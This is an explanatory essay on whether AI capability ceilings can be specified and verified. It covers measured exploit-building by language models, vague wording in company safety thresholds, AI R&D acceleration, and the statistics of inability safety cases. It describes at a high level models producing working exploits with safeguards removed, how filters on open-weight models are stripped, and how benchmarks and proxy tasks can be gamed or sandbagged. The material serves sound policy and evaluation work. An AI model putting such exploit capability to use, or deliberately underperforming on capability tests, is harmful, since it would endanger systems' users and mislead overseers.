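# Capability ceilings for AI: whether limits can be specified and verified task by task

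## What a capability ceiling is

A capability ceiling is a rule that an AI system must not be able to perform a specified task, or to perform it above a stated level. For example, a ceiling could require that language models be unable to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. A model would comply only by lacking that ability. The rule would not limit the model's size or its skill at chemistry, translation or ordinary programming. Another ceiling could cover helping a novice make a biological weapon.

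The software case is easier to picture because testers have measured it. When a vendor fixes a security flaw, it publishes a patch, but many machines run for weeks without it. Attackers study the patch to locate the flaw, then write code, called an exploit, that works against unpatched machines. This used to require scarce specialists, who often took a month or more. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, gave 18 patches for the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine to six models made by Anthropic, the AI company where they work. Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's most capable model, built eight working exploits, the first in just under an hour and all eight in roughly twelve hours. Opus 4.8 built two, two older models built one each, and the other two built none. On 21 patches to the core of Windows, where the source code is not public, Mythos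 Preview produced eight more exploits at about $2,000 each, and no other model produced any. The user need not be an expert either. Anthropic reported that some of its own engineers, who had no formal security training, set Mythos Preview to work overnight and found a complete exploit in the morning.

Mythos Preview clearly breaks the imagined rule. Whether Opus 4.8 does depends on what the rule means by "able", because the model built two Firefox exploits and no Windows ones, though it came close in several trials.

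### What "able" means

*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) defines a capability as the targets a system can reach within given budgets of work and bounds on its input. Including the budget is useful because results can depend on it. Xiao and colleagues allowed each model three attempts per flaw and three million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per attempt. With thirty attempts or better tools, the same models might have succeeded on more flaws. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) adds that a capability is a stable pattern of performance over many similar tasks. One failed item shows little by itself, because the failure can come from ambiguous wording or a fault in the software that reads the answer.

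Let s(B) be the rate at which a model succeeds at a task under conditions B, which cover the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts and the budget. As a working definition, the model has the capability if s(B) reaches some level r under at least one B that a real user could arrange. A ceiling requires s(B) to stay below r under every such B. A breach is therefore much easier to demonstrate than compliance, because one set of conditions is enough to show a breach, while compliance must also hold under conditions that nobody has tried.

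The level r also depends on the task. For a useful skill such as adding up accounts, r should be high, because a model that gets the sum right one time in fifty is of little use. For a dangerous skill, r should be low, because an attacker can discard 49 failed exploits and use the one that works.

Testers estimate these success rates with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the results. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) ran Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 patched flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine inside the Chrome browser. ExploitBench splits the path from flaw to finished attack into 16 separately checked abilities, grouped in five tiers. At the bottom tier, a model triggers the flaw, which proves only that an attacker could reach it. At the top tier, the model runs code of its choosing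 in the whole V8 process. Every model in the comparison could trigger the flaws. Mythos Preview reached the top tier on 21 of the 41 flaws. Only one other model reached the top tier, on two flaws, and only inside a proprietary scaffold, which is software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts.

Turning a flaw into an attack happens in stages, and a ceiling could be set at any of them. Every model that Cheng and colleagues compared would have broken a rule against triggering flaws, but only one would have broken a rule against running arbitrary code, or two if the rule counts what a model can do with a good scaffold.

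### Ability, willingness and safeguards

A model that can build exploits may still refuse to, and a filter may block the request before it reaches the model. The capability, the refusal and the filter come from different stages of development, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes. In pretraining, a model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or other data. Whenever it makes a mistake, the training software adjusts its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its internal units connect. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of chips or more, and produces a base model that has broad knowledge but hasn't been trained to behave in a particular way. Further training (post-training) then shapes how the model uses that knowledge, through smaller sets of examples or through rewards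 for good outputs and penalties for bad ones. Developers train the model to refuse requests at this stage. Finally, they build the model into a product with a chat window, web access and content filters. GPT-5 is a model in this sense, while ChatGPT is a system built from several models and other parts.

Post-training adds skills as well as shaping behavior, and much of the recent progress has come from it and from letting models compute for longer on each task. But programmers do not, at any stage, write a separate exploit-building module that could later be deleted. The ability to build exploits comes from the same training, and is stored in the same weights, as the ability to find and fix bugs.

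Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, name three claims a developer can make about a dangerous task. Inability means that the system cannot do it even with every safeguard removed. Control means that the system cannot do it with the existing safeguards in place. Trustworthiness means that the system could do it but will reliably behave well. A strict capability ceiling requires inability, so filters on Opus 4.8, however good, would not make it meet one. Xiao and colleagues' results are relevant to such a ceiling because they switched the safeguards off when they tested Anthropic's public models. Their figures therefore measure what the models can do, and an ordinary customer would not necessarily have got the same exploits.

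A regulator could write a looser ceiling that applies to the whole system, filters included. That ceiling holds only while the filters stay on, which depends on how the developer releases the model. Users of a hosted model send requests to computers that the developer controls, so the developer can screen requests, keep records, expel users or withdraw the model. If the developer instead releases an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and retrain the published weights. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that nobody can recall such a model after release and that its safeguards are easier to remove. A ceiling that counts the filters would therefore do very little to limit an open-weight model.

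### Ceilings beside other limits

Most of the rules AI companies already have about dangerous abilities are capability thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes these as the most common kind of threshold in company frameworks (*Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, 2025). *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a capability threshold as a predefined level of ability at which a developer needs additional safety measures. The developer may go ahead if the model falls below that level, or if it exceeds the level and the additional measures are adequate. Under a capability ceiling, the developer may not go ahead with a model that exceeds the level, even with additional safety measures.

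The difference mattered in 2025, when several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons, and released them with additional safeguards. A threshold permits such a release, but a ceiling that requires proof of inability would have prevented it.

| Rule | What it fixes | Applied to software attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Capability ceiling | A task the system must not be able to do, or a level it must not exceed | No model may be able to build a working exploit from a patch |
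| Capability threshold | A level of ability that triggers a duty | A developer whose model can build one must add stronger safeguards |
| Compute threshold | An amount of computation in training that triggers a duty | A developer that uses more than 10²⁵ operations must evaluate its model |
| Risk threshold | The likelihood and severity of harm that society will accept | The chance of a given amount of criminal damage may not rise by more than a set number of percentage points |
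| Limit on use | What people may do with the system, or who may use it | Only verified security staff may request exploits |

The compute figure comes from the European Union's AI Act. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) favours the approach in the last row of the table. It proposes that developers give different kinds of users different levels of access, and that policy consider more than the model's capabilities.

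A regulator can also combine a ceiling with a threshold. Koessler and colleagues describe how other industries set two limits on risk. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between those limits, such schemes require operators to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. A regulator applying this approach to exploits might require stronger safeguards for a model that can trigger flaws and forbid a model that can finish the attack.

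### When restricting an ability is worth the cost

Forbidding an ability is harder to justify when it has legitimate uses. Building exploits is a dual-use task, useful for defence and research as well as attack. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as unlikely or less likely to attract working exploits, but Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14. A defender who knew this would install the patches in a different order.

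In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) ask when restricting a capability is warranted. They describe misuse as a chain in which somebody acquires the means, the misuse does harm, and society responds. Societies mostly prefer to act late in this chain, by limiting damage and punishing offenders, because by then they know who did what. Acting at the start is blunt, but Anderljung and Hazell think it is justified when later measures do not suffice, the potential harm is large, and a targeted restriction exists. Nuclear weapons are their example of the first condition, because defence against them is so poor that states try to limit who can get them.

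Their "capability restrictions" cover more than ceilings, including output filters, checks on users and controls on chips. A ceiling corresponds to one item on the list, training models to perform poorly at the tasks that misuse requires. But their method of weighing costs applies to all of them. They call the balance the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and express it as a product of two ratios:

Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

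Targetedness Ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of legitimate uses caught by mistake) × (average effect on a misuse ÷ average effect on a use)

Multiplied out, this is the harm prevented divided by the legitimate value lost, so a result above 1 favours the restriction. (The paper's verbal definition of targetedness turns the fraction upside down. The formula is the version that fits the argument.)

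Suppose, for illustration, that a filter blocks 90% of criminals' requests for exploits and 5% of defenders' requests. Its Targetedness Ratio is 18. A perfect ceiling takes the ability away from everyone, so its ratio is 100% over 100%, or 1. The case for the ceiling then depends entirely on the Value Ratio, which means the ability must do more harm than good in total. If criminals move to another model and defenders do not, or if suppressing the ability damages related ones, the Targetedness Ratio falls below 1, and the ceiling is justified only for a still more harmful ability.

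That is a demanding standard, and some abilities meet it. Anderljung and Hazell cite DeepNude, an application that removed the clothes from people in photographs, and think it would be better if such a capability did not exist. In 2021 two researchers got a drug-discovery model to list over 40,000 toxic molecules within hours on a 2015 laptop. For toxin prediction of this kind, Anderljung and Hazell instead suggest hosted access with a filter on toxic outputs and an approval process for legitimate researchers, which leaves the ability in place. They put at least as much weight on controls outside AI, such as having chemical suppliers screen their orders. A later version of the paper, *Protecting society from AI misuse* (Anderljung, Hazell and von Knebel, 2025), adds the screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

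A safety filter loses most of its advantage over a ceiling when users can easily remove it. People who ran early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion on their own machines could disable its filter by deleting a few lines of code. A filter like that stops few people who are determined to misuse the model. A model that lacks an ability still lacks it after its weights are copied, provided that nobody can cheaply train the ability back in. This is probably the best argument for ceilings, and it applies mainly to open-weight models and to hosted models whose weights might be stolen.

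Restrictions may also be temporary. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, describes the gap between the most advanced models and the widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which to build defences. In May 2026 Cheng and colleagues expected models at the level of Mythos Preview to become widely available within six to twelve months. On this view, a ceiling that only some developers observe would mainly provide a delay, which is valuable if defenders use it. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has for example moved its minor updates from monthly to roughly weekly.

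### What a working ceiling needs

If the balance favours a ceiling on exploit-building, the ceiling still needs a written limit, a test that detects a breach, a way to hold the model below the limit, and someone trusted to check in order to work.

The written limit has to define what "able" means. For example, it might require that a model given a published patch and $2,000 of computing not produce code that takes control of the unpatched program in any of 50 attempts. The budget and the number of attempts are both choices, and they will matter to a developer whose model is close to the limit.

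Exploits are a favourable case for testing. The grader that Xiao and colleagues used on Firefox counted an exploit only if it read a random secret from a file that the program's defences should have put out of reach, and failed to do so on the patched version. A pass is therefore hard to dispute, but a fail is weaker evidence because the model might have succeeded under other conditions. A model's ability to help with biological weapons is harder to test, since no tester can let a user complete the real task.

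Detecting a dangerous capability also doesn't change the model. *Preventing AI Misuse*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, calls detection only a first step, after which the developer must remove the capability or limit what users can do with it. A strict ceiling requires removal. The developer can leave material out of the training data or try to train the ability away afterwards, but either way has to avoid ruining the model's ability to program.

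Anthropic ran its own models on ExploitBench and sent the results and transcripts to the benchmark's developers, who verified them. That arrangement worked while companies wanted high scores to announce. Under a ceiling, the company running the test would have a strong reason to prefer a low score, because a high one would keep its model off the market.

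## Writing a limit for one task

The nearest thing to a written ceiling today is the capability threshold in a company's safety framework. Drafters of either one have to describe a dangerous ability in words that a tester can apply to a particular model.

### How companies word their thresholds

The first threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, covers known chemical and biological weapons and is often labelled CB-1. A model reaches it if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain such a weapon and use it, provided the weapon has "serious potential for catastrophic damages". Anthropic clarifies only "basic technical backgrounds", giving an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics as an example. That covers both a physicist who has never used a pipette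 and a biologist with three years of laboratory classes. Anthropic does not define how much help is significant. If novices with the model finished a laboratory exercise in eight weeks instead of ten, or if three more in every hundred finished it at all, two testers could agree on those results and still disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold.

Anthropic worded its threshold for novel weapons, revised in May 2026, more tightly. The model must "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that currently holds such projects back, so that a well-resourced team no longer needs to recruit one of a small number of leading specialists. Footnotes explain most of the terms. The team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, and the "small number" of specialists means something like hundreds. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models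 of 2023, and the weapon must be capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. The threshold still doesn't specify how reliably the model must replace the specialist, so it is unclear whether a model that did so in one project out of five would count.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets the threshold for known weapons at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons has no such baseline, but "meaningful" is no clearer than Anthropic's "significantly". Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) refers to help for actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm at a severe scale. This is even harder to test, because expected harm depends on how many people try and how much damage each success does, and no test of a model can measure either.

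For software attacks, Anthropic's policy has no threshold at all, although the company's own staff have measured exploit-building in detail. OpenAI's 2025 text places its "High" level at a model that removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant flaws. Mythos Preview's eight Firefox exploits show how much depends on those adjectives. The vendor had already patched every one of the flaws, so a developer could argue that they were no longer operationally relevant. A bank that takes three weeks to install patches would disagree. (The filters that block cyber requests need a finer line again, between one kind of request and another.)

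Vague wording causes a company fairly few problems under the present arrangement. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes how the February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic recommends to the whole industry from what it will do regardless of competitors. Anthropic recommends that, at certain thresholds, developers give a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely, but it does not bind itself to that unconditionally. It does commit to keeping at least its ASL-3 protections (filters, access controls and security measures) for chemical and biological weapons. A company can apply such protections whenever it is in doubt, without ever settling what "significantly" means. Under a ceiling, whether the company could sell the model would depend on the meaning of that word.

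### The parts of a testable limit

A limit that a tester can apply has five parts: the actor who uses the model, the task, the level of success that counts as a breach, the resources allowed, and the baseline, which is what the same actor could do without the model. In the earlier notation, s(B) is the success rate under conditions B, which include the actor and the resources, and r is the level that counts as having the capability.

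Some limits don't need a baseline. When a model does the whole task itself, as Mythos Preview did with exploits, the rule can require s(B) to stay below r. When a person does the task with the model's help, the rule has to limit the uplift, which is how much better people do with the model than without it, because some people would have succeeded anyway.

Drafters most easily forget to specify the resources. A commenter on *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D* asked what it means for an AI to succeed at a task if it needs an "obscene amount" of computation to do so. The table divides the wording of three thresholds in Anthropic's policy into the five parts. For AI research, it covers only the part of the threshold about replacing staff.

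| Part | Known weapons | Novel weapons | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | People with a basic technical background | A team with recent PhDs from top programmes | Anthropic |
| Task | Make or obtain a weapon and use it | Develop a new agent and deploy it | All the work of the company's researchers and research engineers |
| Level of success | "Significantly help" | Replace a leading specialist | "Fully substitute" |
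| Resources | Not stated | Millions of dollars | Costs within a factor of five of competitive |
| Baseline | Not stated | The best AI models of 2023 | The existing research staff |

### Rewriting the threshold for known weapons

A measurable version of CB-1 might read as follows. All the numbers in it, and in the examples after it, are invented for illustration.

> Testers recruit people who have a science degree and no experience of laboratory research. Each person gets twelve weeks, $20,000 and one attempt at an agreed proxy task. One group uses the model with its safeguards removed, and the other uses internet search and the AI models of 2023. The first group's completion rate may exceed the second's by at most 5 percentage points.

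A proxy task is a safe test task chosen so that failing it indicates that one can't do the dangerous task. Let p₀ be the share of people who succeed with the baseline tools and p₁ the share who succeed with the model. The rule limits the difference, p₁ − p₀. It could have limited the ratio, p₁ ÷ p₀, instead, but a model can meet one limit and exceed the other.

Suppose one model raises novices' success rate from 1% to 4%. The 3-point increase is within the five-point limit, but it would break a rule against more than doubling the rate. Now suppose another model does nothing for novices but raises the rate for graduate students in a relevant field from 30% to 45%. If the five-point limit covered graduate students, the 15-point increase would break it, but the new rate would be only 1.5 times the old one, which the doubling rule allows. Which model is more harmful depends on how many people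 in each group try. If 1,000 novices and 20 graduate students made an attempt, the first model would add 30 successes and the second would add 3, so the five-point limit would allow the more harmful model and block the other.

The number of attempts matters just as much. If each attempt is independent, a person with a 4% chance per attempt has a 34% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and a person with a 1% chance has a 10% chance. The model that added 3 percentage points with one attempt adds 24 with ten. Real attempts are not independent, because people learn from failures or repeat mistakes, so a tester can't work out the ten-attempt result from a one-attempt trial.

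A drafter also has to decide how much of the path to the weapon the task covers. Suppose the path has two stages, with success rates of 10% and 5% without the model, and the model raises the first to 50% but doesn't change the second. Success on the whole path rises from 0.5% to 2.5%, and this 2-point rise is within the limit. If the limit applied to the improved stage alone, the rise would be 40 points. The stricter reading allows for the possibility that somebody may later find help with the other stage elsewhere, but a good laboratory teaching tool would probably breach it too.

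A poorly chosen baseline could make the whole rule ineffective. The draft compares each model with the tools of 2023. Suppose a regulator instead used the best models already on the market, and each new generation added 4 points over the last. Every generation would pass, and a developer could fairly argue that its own model had made little difference. But after five generations the total uplift would be 20 points, well past the limit.

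The limit must also specify whether uncertainty counts for or against the developer. If one of 50 people succeeds without the model and two of 50 succeed with it, the measured uplift is 2 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval reaches up to about 9. If a 5-point limit applies only to the measured uplift, the model passes, and developers have a reason to run small trials and hope for a low result. If the upper end of the interval must stay below 5 points, the model fails until somebody pays for a larger trial. With 500 people per group and the same success rates, the upper end falls to about 4 points and the model passes.

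Five points is itself arbitrary. A principled drafter would begin with the harm society will accept and work backwards:

allowed uplift = extra successes tolerated per year ÷ attempts per year

If a regulator tolerates one extra success in a century, and there are ten attempts a year, the allowed uplift is 0.1 percentage points. To measure uplift to within 0.1 points when about 2% of people succeed, a trial would need roughly 150,000 people in each group, and no tester will run one that large. For a catastrophic harm, the limit derived from the risk can therefore be far too small to measure directly, while a limit large enough to measure may permit far more risk than anyone would knowingly accept. A regulator could instead choose an easier proxy task, on which a small difference in danger shows up as a large difference in scores. The wording of the limit would then depend on how well the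 proxy tracks the danger.

### How quantitative the frameworks are

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve company frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. Overall scores ran from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining the risk the company would tolerate, often because they relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

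Stelling and colleagues wanted each framework to pair a measurable indicator of risk with a measurable standard for safeguards, so that reaching the first triggers the second. A hypothetical company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54% overall, but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk, the lowest of the four areas. Copying competitors would therefore help less with thresholds than with governance, where the same company would score 75%. The scores are based on companies' written frameworks, not their conduct, and Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.

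The wording may soon matter in court. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues point out that the legal definition of a violation remains unclear. A prosecutor would have trouble showing that a company had broken a promise about models that "significantly help" novices. Stelling and colleagues also found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" in commitments to major steps like pausing development. Several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which can lead to the sliding baseline described above.

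Companies have a reason beyond convenience for avoiding numbers. Anthropic's first policy was more exact than its later ones, requiring evaluations every three months and a sixfold safety buffer between the tested model and the danger level. In its review of the first year, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and that the extra days had produced better tests. In one area, it had also failed to design the tests to establish the sixfold buffer, because nobody knew how to predict one with confidence. The October 2024 version dropped the buffer and replaced tests named in advance with a duty to argue that a model was far enough from the threshold. Anthropic explained that predefined tests may miss new risks or be stricter than the real threshold requires.

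That is a fair objection to fixing a test in a policy document for years, but a weaker one to stating what the test should measure. A company could leave the choice of proxy task open and still commit to a specific actor, budget, baseline and maximum permitted uplift.

Experts seem to want limits that outsiders can check, whether or not those limits contain numbers. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, reports how 166 experts responded to 98 statements in autumn 2024. Participants generally agreed that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds and governments to enforce them, and that thresholds should be justified and future-proof, with any uncertainty acknowledged. The questionnaire also included "quantitative" as a quality, but the summary of what participants agreed on does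 not. Participants were divided over how to set and justify particular thresholds and how many tiers there should be.

The questionnaire covered capability thresholds separately from "red lines", defined as capabilities that are unacceptable regardless of mitigations. A red line defined this way is a strict capability ceiling. Most participants agreed that a company should disclose a breach of any threshold, but they did not agree on what else it should do. Schuett and colleagues caution that they never asked participants whether thresholds were a suitable tool, and that the survey may have implied they were.

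### Why a machine tool is easier to list

Some export controls set precise technical limits. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about forty states coordinate their controls, lists machine tools by measurable performance. One entry covers lathes with at least two axes that move together to cut a contour. A lathe of this kind with less than a metre of travel is listed if it can return to the same position to within 0.9 micrometres, measured according to an international standard. Exporters generally need a licence for a listed lathe, but listing does not ban its export.

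Limits are easier to write for machine tools, which are also dual-use, mainly because precision is a property of the machine itself. Two competent engineers following the standard will get nearly the same figure. A model's success rate also depends on its prompt, tools and budget. A regulator could list "reaches the top tier of ExploitBench on more than two of the 41 flaws", fix the scaffold and the budget, and have a figure as exact as the one for lathes. But the figure would describe only that setup, and somebody with a better scaffold could do more with the same model. The buyer of an open-weight model can also retrain it, whereas a lathe stays roughly as the factory made it.

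A fixed benchmark creates a further difficulty, which the survey listed as Goodhart's law. A measure becomes less informative once people have a reason to aim at it. While a lathe maker can get below the control limit only by selling a less precise lathe, a developer could get below the limit on 41 known flaws by making its model worse at those 41 without making it worse at others.

AI has one figure like the lathe's, the number of operations used in training. When the US Commerce Department added model weights to its control list in January 2025, it used a figure of 10²⁶ operations, and in May it announced it would rescind the rule. The Frontier Model Forum considers training compute relatively straightforward to measure but a poor guide to danger, since better algorithms can produce a high-risk model with less compute. Drafters therefore have to choose between figures that are easy to measure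 but reveal little about any one task, and figures that describe the task but need a long list of conditions.

### AI research

Unlike tasks involving weapons and exploits, automated AI research has no end point that a tester could recognise, and Anthropic has repeatedly redrafted its threshold for it. The company added the threshold in October 2024 and split it into two levels in March 2025, one for automating entry-level research (AI R&D-4) and one for dramatically speeding up progress. By February 2026, Anthropic had concluded that its model Opus 4.6 did not cross the entry-level threshold, but said that ruling out a crossing was getting harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like".

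The rewrite later that month changed the test to whether AI could compress two years of progress into one. Anthropic then found that people could read this as doubling either the rate of progress in AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers, and in April it specified the former. In July it added that steady or slowing progress does not count, even if progress would be far slower without AI. In the changelog to the July version, Anthropic wrote that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

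The current text offers two ways to cross the line. The first is for the company's models to be able to replace its entire research staff at competitive cost. The second is for the company to "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the doubling. The comparison is with both the rate the company would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI. In Anthropic's example of doubling, computation and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Two years of progress in one would then be 9 × 9 = 81, not 18.

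This is the most numerical wording in the policy, but Anthropic still did not get a clear answer when it applied it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent part of the autumn studying how much AI was speeding up research inside the company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval from roughly 1.3 to 3 times. In the policy's example, that interval corresponds to yearly gains of about 17-fold to 729-fold, a range that includes the 81-fold threshold. METR also thought AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up.

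Outsiders will find the estimate hard to check. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of the redacted material had several plausible readings. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

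In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic concluded that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it told investors in a filing that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) argues that both can be true, since the system card concerns a single model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research. On the narrower question of whether Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, METR (2026) was uncertain but thought it unlikely.

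This is a serious defect in a ceiling because no tester can establish a rate of progress by giving one model a task. The rate depends on a company's staff, its chips and several generations of its models. By the time anyone observes the doubling, the models that caused it already exist. The words "or expect" allow an earlier verdict, but that verdict is a forecast.

An alternative is to name the forbidden activity. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026), a commentator openly wary of new regulation, doubts that this would work for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves the process by which AI gets better. Does it count if engineers use a coding agent to improve a training pipeline? What if the agent runs the experiments and picks the best result? Lorica isn't sure what a ban would prohibit without an enforceable definition.

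In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies disclose how they divide their computing power, so that the public can verify a slowdown. They define "capabilities" as any computation that improves what AI can do, even if it also serves safety. This includes experiments on algorithms and data, training more capable models, and running models internally to support that work. Both of Lorica's cases fit the definition when they happen at an AI company. Dean and Larsen concede that a crisp definition is hard and that many edge cases exist, but they think precision matters little as long as nobody can use the exempt computation to improve capabilities much.

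Westover and Sheffield (2026) discuss edge cases in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* They want a definition that reasonable experts would apply in the same way and that a company couldn't escape by relabelling its projects. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does as a capabilities activity. They exempt some work so that companies can spend the remaining computation on safety and on serving customers, but they would rather count harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up AI. The exemptions for narrow safety research and narrow product development could be dropped if auditors found them too hard to judge. Small jobs don't matter much because the concern is how much computation is used.

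So the line can be drawn tolerably well, but it separates uses of computers rather than abilities. An auditor decides which side a job falls on by looking at who ran it, on what data, and whether the result feeds into training. None of that can be determined from the ability itself. An agent that removes a bottleneck from a bank's fraud-detection pipeline may make the same edit as one that removes a bottleneck from the training code of the next Claude. A rule about use can treat the two differently, but a ceiling on the ability to make the edit would cover both, and would in practice be a ceiling on programming. IFP, a Washington think tank, also starts from activities. It proposes specifying which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and setting thresholds for those. Proposals to freeze the models used for AI research at a fixed level of capability likewise restrict where a model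 may work. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) discusses one such proposal.

A drafter who insisted on a true ceiling could pick one research task with a measurable result. METR judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up partly because of its performance on Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a variant of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. A rule could forbid any model from cutting the training time by more than, say, 20% on a fixed budget. This would be nearly as easy to check as the figure for a lathe. But the task requires profiling code, reading papers and running careful experiments, which are skills that customers in every technical field pay for. And a model that stayed within this limit could still speed up AI research a good deal by cleaning data and fixing other people's bugs.

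## What a low test score proves

One success shows that a model can do a task, provided that the grader is sound and the model did not see the answer in training. Verifying a capability ceiling is always harder, because it requires proving that the model lacks an ability. To prove that, a developer has to rule out everything that might have kept the ability hidden (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024, *Safety Cases*).

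### The inability argument

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a given setting. Companies in nuclear power and aviation already produce them. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, stress that the reviewer presumes the system to be unsafe until the developer argues convincingly otherwise. Clymer and colleagues break an inability argument, which has to hold even without safeguards, into premises, all of which have to be true:

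1. A red team, meaning people who play the part of attackers, has identified ways in which users or the model itself could cause the harm.
2. The red team has designed proxy tasks such that a model that fails them cannot carry out those plans.
3. The model fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, here of people doing the tasks.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out the ability if the model has it.
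5. The model will not gain the ability while it is in use.
6. The red team is about as good at finding harmful strategies as the users and the model would be.

Clymer and colleagues consider a plan in which a model survives and earns money on the internet unaided. Their proxy task is to open an account on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. A model that can't do this presumably can't run a business either. But a model that can open the account may still be unable to run one, so passing the proxy task only removes one reason for thinking the model safe and doesn't prove that it is dangerous.

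Goemans and colleagues wrote a template for such an argument about software attacks. They start with the easiest attacks that would do unacceptable harm, since a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. In one scenario, a technical non-expert uses the model to find or exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of characters. The model must not raise the non-expert's performance to the level of a "Cybersecurity Apprentice", which testers would ideally set by having people attempt the same exercises. Testers would also run the model on its own with tools, because an attacker could do the same. For new kinds of attack, the template relies on monitoring after release.

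The template lists "defeaters", or ways the argument could fail. Developers have a commercial reason to choose exercises that their model does badly on. Governments keep some methods of attack secret, so the red team may not know about them. A state might fine-tune the model on a private collection of flaws that the developer cannot match. Goemans and colleagues also assume, without giving evidence, that the testers have considered every relevant aspect of the exercises and every reason why the scores might be too low.

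The weakest premise is probably that the red team searches as well as users will. Clymer and colleagues single it out as difficult to justify, because a red team is unlikely to find the best scaffold for a task, and users keep inventing new ones after testing ends. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give a deeper reason in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. Aircraft engineers specify what a system will do and then check that it does, whereas AI developers discover a model's abilities after training it, so nobody has a specification that would reveal what the red team missed.

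A developer can compensate by showing that the model is far from having the dangerous ability. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case that allows for a year of expected improvement in scaffolds and prompts, and for further training with over 10% of the original computation. Once improvements exceed these allowances, the developer has to write a new case. The developer of a hosted model can also watch for better scaffolds and withdraw the model if one makes it dangerous. The developer of an open-weight model can't withdraw it, so the margin has to be wide enough from the start.

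Doubts about separate premises add up to greater doubt about the whole argument. Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as either true or false, and suggest attaching probabilities as future work. If the six premises were independent and each 90% likely, the whole argument would be about 53% likely to hold.

### How much fifty failures rule out

Even with well-chosen tasks, a small number of trials can't rule out very much. If a model succeeds at rate p, the chance that it fails n independent trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the success rate:

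upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails all 50 trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is 5.8%. Its true rate could be zero, but a model that succeeds 5.8% of the time would still fail all 50 trials in about one test in twenty.

A user can also try more than once. The chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

At a success rate of 5.8%, a user who tries 20 times has about a 70% chance of succeeding.

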